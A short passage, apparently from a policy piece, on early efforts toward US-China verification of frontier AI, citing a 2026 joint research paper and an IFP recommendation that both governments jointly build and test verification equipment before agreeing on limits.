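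A similar effort for AI has barely started. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust and says that existing methods vary in maturity. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could build and test equipment together for several years before agreeing on any limit.
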